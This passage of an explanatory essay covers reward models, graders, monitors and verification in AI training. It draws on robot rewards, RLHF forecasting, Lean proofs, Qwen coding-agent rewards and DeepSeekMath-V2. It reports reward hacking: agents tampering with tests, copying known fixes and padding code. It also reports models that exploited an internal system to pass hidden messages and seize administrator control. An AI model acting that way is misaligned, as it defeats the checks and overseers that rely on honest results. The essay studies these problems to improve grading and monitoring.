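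A developer would probably have missed this, because success was rising and Robometer seemed accurate. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But the robot accomplished little in most failures. About 17% of failures involved the wrong drawer, and Robometer scored the success above those only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. For the other failures, it did so about 91% of the time. The weighted average, $0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91$, is about 0.85.

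The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}$, shows why the failure grew. Under weak optimization, a kind of outcome $c$ with starting probability $p_c$ changes by about

$$\Delta p_c \approx \frac{p_c}{\tau}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]\Big)$$

Training makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the overall average, even if successes score higher. Robometer's scores averaged 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts, so training made both wrong-drawer attempts and successes more common.

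This suggests a test that requires no training. Developers can run the starting policy, sort its attempts by outcome, and check whether the reward model scores any kind of failure above the attempts it would replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but could stack a decoy instead. It picked cubes by position, so the test should compare the scores for stacking the decoy with those for stacking the red cube.

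| Task and reward | Score of wrong-object attempts | Score to beat | Wrong-object rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, corrected images | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, corrected images | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

Luo and colleagues devised the corrected images as a repair. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place in the simulator, then had Robometer score the new images. A robot that had moved the wrong object no longer appeared to have made progress.

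The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% for the starting policy and 11% for policies trained on corrected images. The test took at most 512 attempts, about a tenth of what one training run used. Its main limitation is that someone has to think of a failure before testing for it. It also covers only what the starting policy already does, so it can't detect an exploit that appears later.

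Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, apply the same idea to repairs of language reward models. A developer samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the old and the new reward model, and calculates the difference $\Delta r$ for each. The forecast for any feature $f$, such as length or the number of headers, is

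$$\Delta f \approx \kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r)$$

The covariance is calculated among responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. $\kappa$ depends on how long training lasts. If $f$ is 1 for one kind of outcome $c$ and 0 otherwise, the covariance is $p_c(\mathbb{E}[\Delta r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta r])$. This is the expression from the robot test, with the change in reward replacing the reward.

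The researchers trained eight edited reward models that rewarded headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than the original did. They fixed their forecasts before running any training. With two of the edits, responses grew so long that many reached the length limit, so the researchers excluded those edits from the main analysis, as planned. For the other six, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which they were consistent, and explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, lists and length after 200 steps. A simpler forecast, based on how much each edit changed the reward for each feature, explained 50%. It failed mostly on length, because an edit that rewards headers also rewards the long responses that tend to contain them.

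The method also worked for the kind of change retraining produces. When the researchers replaced the original reward model with one of three trained on more data, the forecast explained 66% of the response without refitting. Formatting and length increased under all three, as predicted, even though gold reward also rose at first. A better reward model can therefore improve a policy overall while making a known flaw worse.

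Forecasts of quality didn't stay accurate as long. For the unbacked part of the reward, the forecast ranking of the six edits had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking after 20 to 30 steps. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, and the edits that had looked best were among the worst. A developer who judged the edits by a short trial run would have made the same mistake. The ranking of the three real upgrades didn't reverse. The reversals seem to follow edits that make a common feature less valuable, after which the policy moves unusually far from where it started. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. They recommend tracking the KL divergence and repeating the calculation at later checkpoints.

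These experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and features that a simple program can count. Forecasting a change in length requires only the two reward models' scores, but forecasting a change in quality also requires gold scores for the sampled responses. A developer would therefore still need labelers or a judge that can score those responses accurately.

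## Whether graders can improve as fast as policies

To repair a grader, developers need new verdicts that are more accurate than the grader's own. People can supply them for summaries of Reddit posts. For graders to keep pace with policies, such verdicts must stay available as the work becomes superhuman, and that depends largely on whether checking work stays easier than producing it.

### Why checking might stay ahead

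When an answer is easier to check than to find, a grader needs less ability than the policy it grades, as Leike argued in 2023. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Graders should also improve along with policies, because developers can build both from the same new models. Developers can also use more computation on each verdict, for example by running a grader many times to look for flaws that a single run missed.

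Repeated checking works very well if the misses are independent. Suppose that an AI grader notices the flaw in a flawed proof 20% of the time. The chance that $n$ independent checks all miss it is $0.8^n$. But if the grader can never see the flaw in a fraction $b$ of flawed proofs, the chance is

$$b + (1-b)\,0.8^n$$

| Checks | Flawed proofs accepted, $b = 0$ | Flawed proofs accepted, $b = 5\%$ |
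|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 81% |
| 8 | 17% | 21% |
| 64 | Fewer than one in a million | 5% |

Extra computation removes a grader's careless misses but not its blind spots, which do more damage on harder problems. A grader might accept every correct proof and 5% of flawed ones. If half of a policy's proofs are correct, about 5% of the proofs this grader accepts are flawed. If only 1% are correct, as when the problems are at the edge of the policy's ability, about 83% of the accepted proofs are flawed, and training reinforces mostly bad proofs.

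Blind spots are most worrying when the policy and the grader come from the same model, as the optimistic case recommends. A more capable model may have fewer blind spots, but somebody still has to find the ones that remain. Hubinger and Leike's concern about human labels applies here, because if people can't judge the work, their labels won't expose an error that the policy and the grader share.

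### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proof is the extreme case, because the grader makes almost no errors. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write theorems and proofs precisely enough for software to check. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic.

In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) included a written proof and a Lean version. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026), the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it.

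A search this intense would probably have found the weaknesses of a learned grader. It didn't get invalid proofs past Lean, because Lean's kernel checks each step instead of estimating whether the proof looks right. One invalid step makes a proof fail, however good or confident the rest is. Unless it has a bug, the kernel accepts a theorem only if it has been proved from the stated assumptions, which Lean can list for a reviewer, so more optimization produces more proofs rather than more convincing mistakes.

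But Lean checks only the theorem as written. It will accept a proof that 1/0 = 0, because its standard mathematical library defines division by zero that way. It would also accept a valid proof of a theorem about fluids under an outside force when the user wanted one about fluids without such a force. If a policy writes the formal statement as well as the proof, it can earn reward by stating something easier than the problem it received.

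Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. Such a mismatch would mean that the Lean proof doesn't check the written argument, but it wouldn't make the Lean theorem false. Hansen also proves that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result covers every possible text, including the most ambiguous. Mathematicians can find out what a particular Lean theorem establishes by reading its statement and definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

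With formal proof, people only have to judge a few definitions and the statement being proved. This helps a lot in mathematics, where people often agree on what they want proved. It helps much less with a request for a good essay or a sensible research plan, because nobody can write down the statement to be proved.

### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

If reliable checks drive progress, AI should improve faster on tasks that have them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier agents wrote.

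This fits the view that graders hold progress back, but open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and messier, which could explain the gap even if graders aren't the problem. The rejections also show that experts could still recognize the papers' faults, so in late 2026 the problem with grading this kind of work was that expert judgment was expensive, not that it had reached its limits.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that verification often limits the training of research and coding agents more than capability does. It divides verification into at least two checks, whether the record matches what the agent did and whether the evidence is sound. An accurate record of an agent looking up an outdated fact passes the first check but fails the second, so a grader can improve at one without improving at the other.

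### Four kinds of reward for coding agents

Coding lies between mathematics and open-ended work, because tests can check some of what users want. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team argues that checking an agent's code reliably has become harder than producing it. The team wants a reward to be cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to what users want, and robust against a policy that tries to exploit it. It says that most rewards have only two of these qualities, and it studied four kinds:

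| Reward | Task | Problem found | Used in reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Fixing bugs in real projects | Agents looked up known fixes | Yes |
| AI judges of web pages | Building web pages | Policies wrote longer code to please judges that didn't operate the page | Yes |
| Feedback from users | Everyday programming | Only 3.5% of replies after the initial request were positive | No |
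| AI agent that inspects a whole project | Building software from a description | It sometimes repaired the code before grading it | No |

After the team had removed several leaks from the bug-fixing environments, agents that tampered with the test software passed less often than average (41% against 60%), perhaps because they tampered when they were stuck. Agents retrieved the known solution in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of those attempts passed, and reinforcement learning makes successful behavior more common. In a run without monitoring, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of bugs solved without a detected hack fell sharply.

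The team then added a monitor that reads the agent's commands, network access and edits, and reduces the reward for suspicious behavior. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examined recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. These are the averages on three benchmarks of software bugs:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
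| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a detected hack | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without a detected hack | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The monitored model passed the tests less often but solved 50% more bugs without a detected hack, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the wrong model. However, the same monitor penalized hacks in training and counted them in these results. Any trick missing from its list counts as an honest solution, so the true hack rate is at least 0.6%. Still, the monitor judges actions, which are harder to disguise than written reasoning, because an agent that copies a fix has to get it from somewhere.

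This kind of repair also depends on noticing new tricks quickly. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

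To score web pages, the Qwen team began with an AI judge that checked the code and screenshots against a list averaging 26 items. The judge's ranking of eight models correlated closely with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Reinforcement learning depends on individual scores, so a judge can rank models well and still be a poor reward. In training, policies learned to raise their scores from static judges by writing more and more code.

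In the team's replacement, a model plans a series of clicks and other actions on the page, a browser carries them out, and a judge scores what happened. Policies trained on this reward got higher test scores without writing longer code. When the team used the interactive judge to choose the best of four answers as training examples, the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The new judge is better mainly because it has more evidence: it can check whether a button works instead of inferring it from the code.

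The other two rewards have not been under the same pressure. The team took user feedback from 125,528 recorded sessions between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, and trained a model to favor behavior users had approved and avoid behavior they had rejected. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same sessions. The team chose not to train a reward model on this feedback because it expected a stronger policy to exploit one. The experiment used only recorded sessions, so it doesn't show what a policy would do if it could earn reward by pleasing users.

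For whole projects, an AI evaluator wrote and ran its own tests. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some excused failed tests. Better instructions raised the rate at which the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%. With the same instructions, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best project 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for its predecessor, Qwen 3.6 Plus. This improvement is consistent with the optimistic case, although the newer model's accuracy varied by about 10 points between runs. The team used this evaluator only to filter training data.

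The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies improve, so developers have to keep improving the check too. Its results on unit tests and static judges support this for the coding agents it trained. They don't establish the broader claim that checking work is now harder than producing it, because the team didn't measure the difficulty of both on a common scale. Each successful repair relied on something the policy couldn't easily fake, such as a log of its commands or a page running in a browser.

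### Training a proof writer and its checker together

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a learned grader to keep up with its policy. They wanted a model that writes proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Checking was not easy for their models at first. Models that had learned mathematics from final answers often accepted proofs with obvious errors, so DeepSeek had to create the gap between checking and producing that the optimistic case takes for granted. It did so in a loop:

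1. *Learn from experts.* Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier learned to list each proof's faults and predict the score $s$, earning $1 - |s' - s|$ for a prediction of $s'$.
2. *Check the checker.* A verifier could earn full reward by predicting a low score correctly and inventing the faults. Experts therefore scored the verifier's analyses too, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to judge whether the faults were real. Its verdict became part of the verifier's reward.
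3. *Train the proof writer.* The policy wrote proofs and assessed them itself. The verifier's score for the proof had a weight of 0.76 in the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment had a weight of 0.24.
4. *Label the new proofs.* The verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. Confirmed faults gave the proof a low score, and a proof with no confirmed faults after all the attempts scored 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.
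5. *Repeat.* The new labels trained a better verifier, which then trained a better proof writer.

The weights reward the policy for reporting flaws in its own proofs. A fatally flawed proof presented as complete receives 0, one with an accurate description of the flaw receives 0.24, and a complete proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. Before this training, the policy tended to label its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them.

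With the meta-verifier's help, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, while the verifier's accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. Stronger evidence comes from mathematical experts, who graded the finished model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human contestant scored 90. In these attempts, it kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it had gone through 16 rounds. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks.

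This is probably the best evidence here that a learned grader can keep up with an improving policy. The policy trained against a neural network through several rounds of updates, and people whose judgments were not part of the reward confirmed that its proofs were very good. It also shows that learned graders can work beyond the short training runs in which DeepSeek had trusted them for R1.

The labels relied on expert judgment, first through scores for proofs and analyses and later through spot checks. In the last two rounds, automated labels replaced human ones entirely, and DeepSeek reports that they agreed well with expert judgment. A blind spot shared by the policy and the verifier could do the most harm in those rounds. The policy started each round as a copy of the verifier, and the next verifier started from a model trained both to write proofs and to check them. If neither could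 detect a certain kind of flaw, a proof with that flaw would get a score of 1, and the next verifier would learn that such proofs are correct. Spot checks could catch this only while the experts could still find the flaw themselves.

DeepSeek also deliberately taught the policy how its grader evaluates proofs. This helps an honest policy find its own mistakes, but a reward-seeking policy could use the same knowledge to exploit the grader. Mathematics is a relatively safe field for taking that risk because experts broadly agree on whether a competition proof is complete.

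### Training a judge and its rubric writer together

Experts agree less about creative writing or general advice, so a learned grader for such work needs another source of correct answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a fixed set of comparisons labeled with the better response. Their system, Rubric-ARM, has a model that writes a rubric for each prompt and a judge that applies it to two responses. Both began as Qwen3-8B and first learned from examples, then took turns:

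1. With the rubric writer frozen, the judge earned reward when its verdict matched the label, plus a smaller reward for addressing every criterion.
2. With the judge frozen, the rubric writer earned reward when its rubric led the judge to the labeled answer.

If both models changed at once, each would have to adapt to the other's changes. Training the judge first also mattered, because a poor judge can reach the wrong verdict even with a good rubric. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on the researchers' tests of judges from 74.8% to 72.4%. The untrained model had scored 58.9%, and an earlier system whose two parts were trained separately had scored 70.1%. Taking a majority vote of five judges required five times as much judging and raised the new system's score only slightly, to 76.2%.

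Policies also improved. When Qwen2.5-7B trained against this grader with GRPO, its average score on several benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when it trained against a rival grader that also reasons before judging. In a separate experiment with three rounds of DPO, the average score rose after each round. But part of the GRPO gain came from longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the GRPO policy's score rose by 22.7 points, but by only 8.6 after correcting for answer length.

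The fixed comparisons keep the judge and rubric writer tied to outside labels, but they also limit what the two models can learn. The rubric writer is rewarded for predicting the labels, so if the labels favor longer answers, it will probably learn to write criteria that favor them too. Extra rounds of training can help the models learn more from the comparisons, but they add no outside information. The judge and rubric writer improved together before policy training and then stayed fixed, so the results don't show whether such a grader could keep up with a policy that adapts to it.

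### Helping people judge harder work

When people can no longer label work reliably on their own, AI systems might help them. In recursive reward modeling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2018, people use AI assistants to evaluate work, and their verdicts train a stronger model that can assist with the next round. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who only has to decide which argument withstands the other side's criticism. Both methods assume that checking work is easier than producing it, but they apply this assumption to small parts of the work, such as a single disputed step in a proof.

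DeepSeek used a simple version of assisted judgment to label proofs. Its annotators read several of the verifier's analyses of each proof and reviewed the faults listed in them. DeepSeek found that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one from scratch, which later allowed it to automate the labeling. The Qwen team similarly found that human evaluators of web pages agreed more often when they had a good rubric, partly because they were less likely to prefer an impressive page that didn't work.

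In both cases, the help made people faster or more consistent at work they could already judge. DeepSeek's experts did not have to evaluate proofs beyond their understanding. An assistant can report only the faults it finds, and one built from the same model as the policy may miss what the policy misses, in which case the person reviewing its list will find nothing wrong.

Researchers could measure this using formal mathematics. They could take written proofs whose steps Lean has already confirmed or rejected, and ask people who lack the training to judge the proofs alone to do so with an AI assistant's help. They could then train a policy against those assisted verdicts and see whether people accept a larger share of flawed proofs. Without this optimization, the test would measure only how well assisted people judge ordinary proofs. As with reward models, that is weak evidence of how well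 they would judge proofs a policy writes to persuade them.
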